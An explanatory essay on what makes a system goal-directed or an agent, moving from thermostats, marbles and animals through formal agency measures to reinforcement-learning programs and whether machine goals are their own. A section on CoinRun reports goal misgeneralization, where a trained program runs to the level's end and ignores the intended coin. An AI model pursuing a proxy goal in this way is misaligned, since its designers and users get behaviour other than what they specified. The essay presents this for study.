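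Wiener used the thermostat as an example in a 1948 book (Beni and Friston, *Carving teleology at its joints*, 2024). A thermostat set to 20 degrees will hold the room at 18 if its thermometer reads 2 degrees too high. One person may say its goal is a room at 20 degrees and it is failing. Another may say its goal is a reading of 20 and it is succeeding. They agree about every detail of the feedback, so the feedback alone can't show which of them is right.

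### The marble in the bowl

In the 1970s the philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a definition of goal-directedness that would apply to people, tissues and machines. Its two criteria are persistence, which means continuing toward the goal despite disturbances, and plasticity, which means being able to reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, cites Nagel's own example of the human body keeping the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent.

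A marble in a bowl has both marks of goal-directedness. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it starts, and it rolls back if someone nudges it. Few people would say that the marble is trying to reach the bottom, so Nagel added a condition called orthogonality, which is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law.

Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. Roughly, it requires that the disturbance and the correction could vary independently. Only the thermostat's wiring connects a cold room to a burning boiler, so if someone cuts the wire, the room can get cold without the boiler coming on. The marble has no such wire, because pushing it up the side of the bowl already produces the force that pulls it back. But one could answer that the curve of the bowl does the same job as the wire, since flattening the bowl also stops the marble from returning.

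Okasha raises two further problems for any definition based on behaviour. First, behaviour fits too many goals, as with the faulty thermostat. Second, the goal may not exist. A salmon can swim toward the stream where it hatched even after the stream has dried up, and then no signal from the goal can be steering it. He adds that people, the clearest examples of things with goals, may show little persistence because they often give up or change their minds.

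He concludes that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, it is probably an inner representation of the end state that helps to cause the process. If many of the usual examples lack one, he thinks we should stop treating them as a natural kind, a class that exists however we choose to sort things. We might group them together only because they all look to us like the work of something with an aim. People tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. Knowing how a tadpole turns into a frog also doesn't help a biologist understand how a salmon finds its stream.

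This last consideration is weaker than it looks. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch work so differently that understanding one is little help in understanding the other, but both can be accurate, and we don't project that accuracy onto them. Persistence and plasticity could be real features of this kind, though a marble would then have them too.

### A larger structure that directs a smaller one

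The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock hold, in *Agency as Internal Control*, that even a rock falling down a well is goal-directed, though only minimally. On their account, which they call field theory, a thing is goal-directed when a larger structure, the field, surrounds and directs it. In the rock's case, the field is the Earth's gravity.

Babcock and McShea's main example is a dung beetle that has taken a ball of dung from a pile. Other beetles may steal the ball, so it has to get away without circling back. It keeps to its course over stones and through grass by using the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When experimenters put a small shield over a beetle's head to block its view upward, it could not find its way from the pile. Babcock and McShea argue that no mechanism inside the beetle could keep it on course alone. A beetle that relied on a stored series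 of steps would go wrong after its first stumble, whereas one that uses the sky can correct its course from wherever it ends up.

The light can hold a beetle to a course, but something in the beetle must determine which course that is, since beetles leave the same pile in different directions under the same sky. *Mind Everywhere*, which defends ascribing goals very widely, similarly objects that biologists also need to know how an organism interprets the field.

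For Babcock and McShea, agents are the goal-directed systems that have some of their directing fields inside them. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one carried out by a current and the other wanting to escape the noise of some children. Both are goal-directed in the broad sense, but only the second is moving away as an agent, because the brain states that direct her muscles are parts of her. This account fits Frankfurt's spiders well, since the boy with the strings directs one spider's legs from outside, while the other spider's own nervous system directs its legs from within.

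Agency comes in degrees, depending roughly on how many levels of internal direction a system has. A beetle has more agency than a bacterium, and a person has more than a beetle. A hurricane has a little, because its rotating winds direct its eye.

The theory also implies that a bacterium has more agency when it swims aimlessly than when it follows a food gradient, because the gradient then has some of the control. Babcock and McShea accept this because they think that agency, like many biological traits, is most useful in moderation, and that an organism benefits from giving up some of it to its surroundings. An aimless bacterium is still goal-directed in their sense, since its larger structures direct its smaller ones.

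But field theory has serious drawbacks. Most people who ask whether a bacterium acts are asking about its swimming toward food, not about which parts of it control which. Plenty of internal direction also isn't action. When someone shivers, her brain directs her muscles from inside her body, yet Burge seems right that shivering is something that happens to her. Field theory separates what comes from outside a body from what comes from inside it, but an account of action also has to separate what the whole animal does from what only its parts do.

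### Explaining by goals

Dennett describes three ways an observer can predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as it is meant to, as people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, asks what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing a chess computer can't calculate its moves from its circuits, but she can assume that it wants to win and will see the threat to its queen.

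In Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it does predicts its behaviour reliably and well. He doesn't think everything meets this test. One could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this would teach us nothing new about it. A thermostat is a less clear case. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees does help us predict its behaviour, but no more than describing its design would.

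The biologist Michael Levin applies this approach to cells and tissues. In *Mind Everywhere*, he and the bioethicist David Resnik hold that a system has a goal if the tools of goal-based sciences, such as control theory and the study of behaviour, work well on it. By this standard, a thermostat is an agent but a lump of granite is not.

They give examples of tissues that reach an end by unusual means. Barium blocks a process that the cells of planarian flatworms need, and a worm placed in it loses its head. The worm then increases the activity of a handful of genes and grows a new head that tolerates barium, although its ancestors apparently never encountered the chemical. Newts can have cells of very different sizes, depending on how many copies of their DNA the cells carry, and still grow to the right size and shape.

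To test whether goals are the right level at which to describe a system, Levin and Resnik also propose comparing the size of an experimenter's intervention with the size of its effect. In one experiment, a treatment during the first 24 hours caused a vertebrate's leg to regrow over the next year and a half. The researchers didn't have to control each cell, which suggests that the tissue could regulate the details of regrowth.

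The ratio of effort to result is by itself a poor guide to whether a system is goal-directed, since a single push can bring down a long line of dominoes or start an avalanche. The flatworm and the newts are better evidence. They show a more demanding kind of persistence than the marble does, because the usual result still appears when something in the usual process has changed.

Levin and Resnik say that detecting agency depends on the observer and is not objective, but that experiments settle whether a given description brings an objective benefit. These claims are compatible if the first is about who can notice a goal and the second is about whether the description works. A biologist without the idea of a target anatomy might never think to test a worm in barium, but the worm's response to barium doesn't depend on the observer.

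### When goal explanations help and what they leave out

Bourrat and Barron separate two questions that they think this approach treats as one. The first is whether a system is even a candidate for having goals, and the second is whether mentioning goals helps to explain something.

For the first, they propose imagining the thing moved somewhere else in its normal environment and asking whether it could keep itself going and reproduce. A free-living cell, most animals and a whole hive of bees could. A gene could not, because the cell copies it only as part of a longer stretch of DNA. A heart would die unless a surgeon reconnected it, and a patch of skin is also a poor candidate because it needs a blood supply. On this test, if the goal of regrowing a leg belongs to anything, it belongs to the animal, and someone who ascribes it to the tissue is mistaking a part for the whole.

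The thought experiment gives sensible results in most cases, but it tests for independence more than for goal-directedness. If a system strictly has to be able to reproduce, a mule fails. Salamander tissue also fails because it couldn't survive on its own, yet it regrows just the amount of limb that is missing. Levin could say that this regulation is what he means by a goal. Bourrat and Barron consider only the goals of surviving and reproducing, so the two sides are partly talking about different things.

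On the second question, they allow that goal explanations can be useful even for things that are not candidates. A full mechanical account of the heart, including the flow of blood through elastic tubes and the chemistry of muscle, would fill a book, but it is often enough to say that the heart is for pumping blood.

Describing a system by its goal can also mislead. Worker bees collectively control the queen more than they serve her, but biologists once missed this because they thought a worker's role was to serve the queen and raise her young, which explained much of what workers do. In the 1960s, critics similarly objected that explaining animal behavior as being for the good of the group ignored how natural selection acts on the individuals within it.

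These failures bear on whether goals are only a way of describing things. The claim about the worker bee was a description in terms of a goal, and it turned out to be wrong. If such descriptions were only a matter of convenience, research could have shown this one to be inconvenient but not false.

### Two formal tests

Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to make such claims exact enough to calculate. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule, possibly involving chance, for choosing actions based on what the system observes. The paper also derives a procedure for finding agents in experimental data.

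Suppose a mouse runs down a forked passage with cheese at the end of the left branch, and turns left nine times out of ten. A ball that rolls down a similarly forked track also goes left nine times out of ten. An experimenter then moves the cheese to the right branch in both, and gives the mouse time to learn.

| | Turns left when the cheese is on the left | Turns left when the cheese is on the right | Adapts? |
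|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 90% | 10% | Yes |
| Ball | 90% | 90% | No |

The mouse passes because changing the result of a left turn changed how often it turns left. This test is close to Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. Hershberger's chicks, which kept running after a bowl that moved away from them, would fail it.

A thermostat would fail the test too. If someone wires it to a cooler instead of a boiler, it will keep turning the cooler on when the room is cold. But the householder would soon notice and have the wiring fixed, so the thermostat and householder together would pass. The result depends on which system someone tests and how long they wait. For example, a bacterium that keeps swimming toward a new poison fails, but its descendants may pass.

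In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how well we can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it is pursuing a particular utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for not getting it. The better the assumption predicts what the system does, the more goal-directed the system is toward that utility function.

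To make such predictions, they use maximum entropy policies. For each average utility the system could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the hypothesis assumes nothing beyond that level of success. If there were three branches and a mouse found the cheese 80 per cent of the time, this policy would split the other 20 per cent equally between the two empty branches.

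For a single choice among n actions, one can write the score as follows, in simplified notation:

```
score = the largest value, over all hypotheses h, of
        Σ p(a) × log2( h(a) / (1/n) )
```

Here p(a) is how often the system takes action a, h(a) is how often a hypothesis says it will, and 1/n is the prediction of someone who expects random choices. With two branches, the best hypothesis for the mouse is that it turns toward the cheese 90 per cent of the time:

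```
0.9 × log2(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53
```

| How often it turns toward the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

The last row is correct because a mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident as one that reaches it nine times out of ten. MacDermott and colleagues make this point, and mention that one might prefer to give such a mouse a negative score.

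The ball also scores 0.53 as long as the cheese stays on the left, since it goes left as often as the mouse does. If the experimenter moves the cheese at random and the mouse can see where it is, the mouse still scores 0.53, but the ball reaches the cheese only half the time and scores zero. Predicting behaviour in one fixed situation therefore cannot distinguish a mouse from a ball, and the situation has to vary, as Kenton's test requires.

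### In the eye of the beholder?

Two papers from 2025 conclude that no test of this kind could measure an objective property of a system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) starts with problem cases for MacDermott's measure. In one, a mouse searches for cheese in a maze that has none. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so every way of behaving scores zero.

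This is a serious limitation, because the measure compares behaviour with what would work in the actual maze, while a mouse acts on how it takes the maze to be. A mouse that runs straight to the corner where the cheese used to be is plainly pursuing cheese, as the squirrel was pursuing the nut that a jay had taken. The same problem arises with Okasha's salmon. There can still be a fact about what the mouse is after, and one could find it out by putting cheese in various places and seeing what the mouse did.

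Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice in one maze. If the first mouse turns away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the second mouse's best move depends on which is true. To model one mouse, a researcher has to model how that mouse models the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. This is a good reason to doubt that the measure will be practical when many agents interact, but a quantity can be real even if it is too hard to compute.

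Their main argument is more general:

1. A behavioural measure can only say how well a system's behaviour fits a goal that a researcher has specified.
2. The same behaviour fits many goals, such as eating this piece of cheese, eating any cheese, or not being hungry.
3. Looking inside the system doesn't show which goal is the right one, because different inner states can serve the same goal, and goals depend partly on things outside the system.
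4. So what researchers measure is a relation between the system and their way of modelling it.

The second step is true of any single run through a maze, but much less so of everything the mouse would do. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese, and whether it would go for cheese that it could only eat later. Experiments could test both. Adams and Dickinson's work on devalued food shows that a rat's lever pressing can depend on which of two foods it would bring, not just on whether it would bring food. Some uncertainty will remain, because no experiment could separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, though in that case there may be nothing left to be uncertain about.

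To support the third step, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they infer that goals have no distinctive internal signature. But a network that sorts points into two groups hardly has a goal, and one program's failure to find a signature doesn't show that none exists.

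They also cite a 2024 study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice learn how far they have got through a task. They take this to mean that a mouse need not represent a goal explicitly to reach it. They may be right, but the mouse's brain can't register being halfway there without in some way registering what counts as the end.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) approaches agency through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It takes Barandiaran's three conditions for agency, splits the last one in two, and argues that applying any of the resulting four requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. The paper calls a set of such choices a reference frame.

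| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is an individual | Where to draw its boundary | The stick in a person's hand may count as part of her or as part of her surroundings |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causal variables to include | One set of variables may reveal an agent where another does not |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill |
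| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule can give different outputs for different inputs |

Since a system is an agent only if it meets all four conditions, they conclude that it is an agent only relative to a frame. They acknowledge that they have not defined frames mathematically or proved the claim, and they leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention, from Dennett, is to prefer the frame that predicts or explains best.

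The argument works best for the second condition. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds agents only relative to a choice of variables. If a model of the maze has no variable for the cheese's location, no intervention in the model can move the cheese, and the mouse will look no different from the ball.

Abel and colleagues' argument is less convincing for the other conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed their network of mutually dependent processes so that no observer would have to draw a system's boundary. Abel and colleagues do not consider whether this proposal succeeds. They rely on people being able to draw boundaries in several places, which Barandiaran could accept.

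The argument about adaptation seems to involve an ambiguity in the word "adaptive" more than a dependence on frames. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but its rule for responding to the temperature never changes. Two people can agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the thermostat is adaptive, if one is thinking of its output and the other of its rule.

As for goals, Abel and colleagues cite the result that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. For the same reason, the hypothesis that a system has this reward predicts nothing about what it will do, and it always scores zero on MacDermott's measure. A rock also scores zero for the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, because it can't do anything to affect the outcome. Abel and colleagues would reply that preferring goals that predict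 well is itself a choice of frame. It is, but the choice is hardly arbitrary, because a hypothesis that predicts the mouse's next turn does so no matter who tests it.

### Does relativity to a frame make agency unreal?

The word "frame" comes from physics, where an object's speed depends on the frame it is measured in. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts, and a rule converts one into the other. Frames for agency have no such rule yet, so the comparison shows only that something can be both relative and real.

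Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, gives an example of how agency might be both relative and measurable. He asks whether a system has more agency than its parts, and looks for cases where it accepts a loss now for a greater gain later. The marble always rolls downhill, so it may get stuck in a small dent in the side of the bowl. A system that could climb out of the dent to reach the bottom would show a kind of goal-directedness that the marble lacks. Whether a system has more agency than its parts depends on how a researcher divides it into parts, but once she has done so, she can't choose the answer.

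Beni and Friston look for an objective difference between kinds of goal-directedness. They contrast systems that merely respond to what is happening with systems that model what would happen if they took various actions. They think people have goals in this second sense and the weather does not. The rat that presses less for a food it has come to dislike may have such a model, while a thermostat clearly doesn't. It may be hard to establish whether a system contains such a model, but the answer doesn't obviously depend on the observer.

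Even Dennett, whose view depends most on observers, holds that beliefs and goals are real. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They can foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders shares. But they would miss the fact that very different movements, such as typing the order or phoning it in, would have had the same result. In this sense a goal is a real pattern in what a system does and would do. An observer needs the right interests to notice the pattern, but doesn't create it.

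People can also be mistaken about such patterns. Okasha uses the jumping spider *Portia* to show how we read too much into behaviour. Citing the psychologist Louise Barrett, he says that the spider does not plan its detours and only follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. That rule might describe how the spider scans a route, but it doesn't explain very well how spiders picked the correct walkway after the prey was out of sight and the experimenters had emptied the boxes. Both sides expect experiments to decide whether *Portia* plans, and neither would be satisfied with the answer that it does in one frame and not in another.

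For the thermostat, that answer may be the best available. Everyone agrees that it corrects for a cold room, that it doesn't learn when someone reverses its wiring, and that describing what it wants adds almost nothing to a description of its design. Someone who knows all this and still wonders whether it really has a goal may only be wondering how to use the word "goal".

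## Can a trained machine have objectives of its own?

A thermostat never changes its rule, whatever results from its switching. Reinforcement learning is a way of building machines that change their behavior based on results. A program starts by acting more or less at random and becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to a good score.

Computer scientists routinely call such programs agents. Wong points out that the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines artificial intelligence as the study of agents without defending the claim that artificial systems can act. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends calling the trained system a "policy" instead, to avoid assuming that it is an agent.

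### How a program learns from reward

Suppose a robot runs the same maze many times. At each step it is in some state, such as standing at a junction, and takes an action, such as turning left. The action leads to a new state and a reward, which is just a number. Training is meant to produce a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over a whole run.

In this maze, turning right at the junction earns a reward of 2 and ends the run. Turning left earns nothing but leads to a corridor, where going forward earns 10. A robot that chose based only on the next reward would always turn right.

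A common method called Q-learning avoids this by storing a value for each action in each state. The value is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the robot takes that action and then chooses well. After each action, the robot corrects the estimate:

```
error     = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − old value
new value = old value + α × error
```

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far each error moves the estimate. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every value start at 0. The first time the robot goes left and then forward, it finds the 10, and the value of going forward rises to 5. The value of turning left stays at 0, because the robot updated it before it had found anything in the corridor. On the second such run, turning left leads to a state whose best action is now worth 5:

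```
error     = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
new value = 0 + 0.5 × 4.5   = 2.25
```

The estimate for turning right never rises above 2, so left is now the better choice, although turning left has never itself earned anything.

| Runs to the left | Value of turning left | Value of going forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many | 9 | 10 |

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes this as passing credit for a reward back through the actions that led to it. His main example is DQN, a 2015 program that combined Q-learning with a neural network. It learned to play Atari games at a human level from the screen pixels and the score.

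### Storing values or looking ahead

The maze robot stores a value for turning left, but not what the turn leads to. Computer scientists call this kind of learning model-free. Suppose the prize drops from 10 to 0 after long training. If the robot always takes the action with the highest stored value, it will turn left five more times before that action's value falls below 2. The overtrained rats similarly kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

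A model-based learner stores what each action leads to separately from how much each state is worth. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of expected next states and another of expected rewards. It adds up the expected reward for every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action in the best sequence. If such a program learned that a reward was now worthless, it could choose a different action on its next run. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* links this to the distinction psychologists draw between habitual and goal-directed control, which they test by devaluing a reward.

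The model-based learner is the better candidate for having an objective, because its tables represent the prize's location, while nothing in the model-free robot represents the prize. Those tables can be wrong, so if someone moves the prize, the model-based learner will head for the old location, like the squirrel digging for a nut that a jay has taken.

Some recent accounts hold that agency requires a model. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would result from its actions. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose three criteria for agency, including that coherent action follows from a model of the world. Both accounts would apparently exclude a simple Q-learner.

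### Butlin's case for artificial agents

Butlin includes both kinds of learner. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought can come to govern behaviour only through learning. Suppose a bird learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and pecking in that state brings food. The state comes to cause pecking partly because it correlates with the presence of red pellets. For Dretske, the state then represents the pellets, and the pecking is an action. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but it didn't acquire that connection through learning.

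Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigns each category a probability for a given image, receives the correct label and adjusts its connections. An internal pattern that correlates with pandas comes to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

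AlexNet's answer doesn't affect which image comes next, whereas the maze robot's turn determines which state it faces next. AlexNet's feedback also gives the right answer, while the robot's reward indicates only how well things are going. The robot can therefore learn to take an action because of what that action makes possible later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and has this sensitivity.

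| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| DQN or R-Max | Yes | It learns to choose actions for the reward they lead to later |
| A reinforcement learner that no longer learns | Yes | Its outputs still result from the earlier learning |
| AlexNet | No | Its outputs don't affect its next inputs |
| A planner with a model supplied by its programmer | No | It has learned nothing |
| A program that finds the best-paying of several slot machines | No | Its choices don't change the situation it faces |
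| A program trained to copy a reinforcement learner's choices | No | It learned to match examples, not to get results |

The last verdict is the hardest to accept, because the copy and the original could make the same move in every situation, yet only the original would be an agent. Butlin says agency depends on a system's history as well as what it is now disposed to do. He accepts that "swampman", an imaginary perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent either, even though he could reach for a cup and try another cupboard if it wasn't there.

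Butlin requires a history because it supplies a standard of success. On a common view in the philosophy of biology, a heart is for pumping because pumping led natural selection to preserve hearts. Learning also preserves whatever has the right effects. Butlin adds that selection and learning often give functions only to parts, whereas reinforcement learning gives a goal to the whole system, because the whole system interacts with its surroundings over a run. This is a new way to meet Burge's demand that an action belong to the whole individual.

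But Frankfurt's spiders differ in what guides their legs now, and we can see this without knowing their past. The learning requirement also fits some animals badly. A newly hatched turtle crawls to the sea without having learned to, so by this requirement its first crawl is not an action. Butlin says it would support his account if most animals were agents and most other organisms weren't, but he leaves that test for later. His account is more convincing as a sufficient condition for having a goal than as a necessary one.

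According to Dung, Butlin argued in a 2023 paper that model-based learners act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. He suggests that acting for reasons may also require beliefs that the system can combine flexibly, and an ability to reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them.

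### When the program pursues something else

A program trained by reinforcement learning might not pursue the reward its designer chose, even if all goals can be thought of as maximising a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists that idea about goals as a dogma of the field.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. In new levels with the coin somewhere else, the program still dodged the hazards, but it ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, because the program's skill carried over to the new levels but the intended goal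 did not.

During training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned exactly the same reward, so the reward could not favour either. More varied training can separate them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level largely removed the problem, even when the coin was later placed anywhere in the level.

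The learning method matters too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard program trained on 100,000 levels also ran straight past the coin. It scored slightly above the paper's baseline, but plausibly only because it had learned to avoid hazards and not get stuck. Another program, trained on the same kind of levels with the coin always at the right, did go for the coin. It used a method called ACE and kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward there.

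What the standard program pursues depends on what "pursue" means. On Butlin's account, its goal is to get more reward, because its training selected for that, so it fails when it misses the coin. But someone predicting its next move would do better to assume that it is heading for the end of the level. Reward is the standard for judging the program, while the end of the level is what it is trying to reach, if it is trying to reach anything. It may have learned only to move right whenever the way is clear, without representing the end of the level, in which case it has a goal but not an objective.

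### Are a machine's goals borrowed?

In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of artificial systems. A passenger, for example, tells a driverless car where to go. Wong discusses Ågerfalk's (2020) more general claim that machines act on behalf of people and organisations, so their agency is parasitic on human agency. Wong replies that even a parasitic agent acts, so we still need to know what its acting consists in.

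That reply leaves open whose goals the machine is pursuing. The argument about this has three steps, each of which depends on an assumption:

| Step | Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | The designer chose the machine's goal, so the goal is the designer's | Where a goal comes from settles whose it is |
| Reply | Evolution gave animals their goals, and those goals are still their own | Design and natural selection are alike in the way that matters |
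| Rejoinder | An organism's goals serve its own continued existence, and a machine's do not | Serving its own existence is what makes a goal a system's own |

The first assumption is too simple. A violinist who started playing only because her parents insisted can come to want to play well for herself. The CoinRun program ran past the coin, which nobody wanted it to do, so a designer's choice of reward doesn't settle what a machine does either. But departing from what its designers wanted isn't enough to make the program's goal its own. A photocopier that smudges a page departs from the original, and the smudge isn't the copier's own contribution in any interesting sense.

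Learning gives some machines independence in how they reach a goal. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found new moves. Its developers said it played better as they removed human input. But the developers still chose the goal, which was winning. Chai and Railton note that animals and people can form and revise their final goals as well as the steps toward them, and they see nothing in the idea of agency that requires goals to come from outside.

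The reply from evolution is also incomplete, because natural selection had no aims to pass on, whereas a designer wants the coin before the program exists. So perhaps calling a goal "borrowed" means that someone else still holds it, and not just that it came from outside. But two individuals can hold the same goal. When a passenger asks a taxi driver to go to the station, getting there becomes the driver's objective too.

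Dung thinks an account of agency should not exclude artificial systems because of their origin. His main reason is that such an account is more useful for comparing systems, but this doesn't show that design and evolution are alike. A comparison with the rat is more persuasive. Evolution made sugar rewarding to rats, and one rat then learned to press a lever for it. Similarly, a designer chooses a program's reward, and the program then learns to turn left at a junction. If the program had no objective of its own because something else set its reward, the rat would have none either.

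The rejoinder uses the argument from precariousness again to tell them apart. A rat has to eat to stay alive, whereas the maze robot will be in the same condition whether or not it finds the prize. The male *Antechinus* shows that survival need not depend on each goal separately, so the argument can at most require the owner of a goal to be the kind of thing whose existence depends on what it does.

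An engineer might try to meet this requirement by building a robot that shuts down unless it reaches a charger in time. Theorists of autonomy could reply that a flat battery doesn't destroy the robot, which will work as before if someone recharges it a month later, whereas a rat that has starved to death can't be revived. This objection doesn't rule out every possible machine, since Barandiaran and colleagues allow that a self-maintaining network of habits might be enough.

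A model-based learner can represent an outcome, act to bring it about and change course when it learns that the outcome has lost its value. In that sense the objective is the machine's own, because its own representations and learning direct what it does. This doesn't show that the outcome matters to the machine. The objection that a machine's goals are borrowed seems most plausible when people treat doubts about whether the outcome matters to the machine as doubts about whether the objective is its own.

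### Three ways to grade artificial agents

Several theorists describe how much agency a system has, or what kind, instead of giving a single yes or no. Dung uses five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks out or maintains certain states, and at higher levels weighs the value of possible outcomes.
- Autonomy: it starts its own behaviour, and at higher levels relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
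- Efficacy: it affects the world without someone else's help.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, using what it has learned about what leads to what.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons.

One system has more agency than another, in Dung's strict sense, only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Two systems often can't be ranked this way. For example, a bacterium affects the physical world directly, while a program that plays a video game affects only a virtual one. But the program can learn to act now for a later reward, and the bacterium, as far as its chemotaxis goes, cannot, so neither has more agency than the other. The scheme also implies that a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, lacks efficacy but is otherwise fully an agent.

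Chai and Railton use seven capacities. They apply them to a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system, and to a robot vacuum cleaner. They don't score the two on each capacity, but their descriptions suggest something like this:

| Capacity | Sponge larva | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Detects light and threats | Has a map of the room |
| Goal-directedness | Finds a place on a reef to anchor | Keeps the floor free of dust |
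| Expectation of value | No sign of it | No clear sign of it |
| Decision-making | Swims toward light and dodges threats | Starts or stops according to the dust |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Cannot plan | Checks the dust periodically, but need not plan |
| Learning | No sign of it | Learns the map by wandering |
| Autonomy | Needs nobody to start it | Starts itself, on a task people gave it |

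Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. Each uses what it detects and its own resources to get something done, unlike a grain of sand in a current or a speck of dust in a draught, even if the movements look similar. This is close to Frankfurt's contrast between the two spiders.

The vacuum cleaner does better than the larva on this profile, mainly because it learns. But none of the seven capacities covers the fact that the larva can die if it settles in the wrong place. Someone who thinks agency begins with life would say the scheme leaves out the most important difference between them.

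Tomasello sorts agents into four kinds, from goal-directed lizards to humans who share norms, rather than placing them on sliding scales. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he argues that researchers who want more human-like artificial intelligence could learn from how these kinds of agency evolved.

Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, explains that agents evolved because natural selection cannot prepare an organism for every situation it might meet, so some organisms evolved to pursue goals, make decisions and monitor the results. Designers of driverless cars cannot prepare a car for every situation either, so his advice to study animals is sensible. A model-based learner already resembles his intentional agents, such as squirrels, in one respect, since it works through possible actions before it takes one.

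But machines don't have to acquire these abilities in the order that animals evolved them. A chess program can look many moves ahead without ever having kept a body upright or found food. If Tomasello's later kinds of agency depend on the earlier ones, such a program only imitates part of intentional agency. Otherwise, his sequence describes how agency evolved in our ancestors, but not what every agent needs.

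### Does grading agency say where it begins?

Dung's scale of agency has a zero, so it can mark where agency begins. He holds that a system with no goal-directedness scores zero on the other dimensions too, so it isn't an agent at all. A robot that picked its movements entirely at random would move without help and might knock over a vase, but it would not be acting, because it would have no goal.

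To decide whether a system has any agency at all, however, Dung relies only on Dennett's test of whether it is useful to attribute goals to the system. This test excludes tables and pocket calculators and includes bacteria and chess programs. People disagree about whether it is useful to attribute a goal to a thermostat, and the other four dimensions can't settle the question because they only describe agents that have already passed the test.

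Chai and Railton set no threshold for agency. They allow that a motion-sensitive light switch might have the most minimal dimension of agency, but add that we don't think of it as having much. They call the capacities they list a functional kind, meaning that the capacities work together to let a system pursue a goal in varying circumstances. This explains why the capacities belong on one list, but not how many of them a system needs to count as an agent.

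For an engineer choosing between two robots, it may not matter whether either counts as an agent, because a profile gives more information about what each can do than the word "agent" would. Dung leaves open whether his account describes the nature of agency or is just a useful way of comparing systems. If it is only useful, it replaces the question of where agency begins with several others that are easier to test. But two philosophers could agree on every entry in the profiles of the larva and the vacuum cleaner and still disagree about whether both act or only the larva does.

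## Are language-model agents agents in any of these senses?

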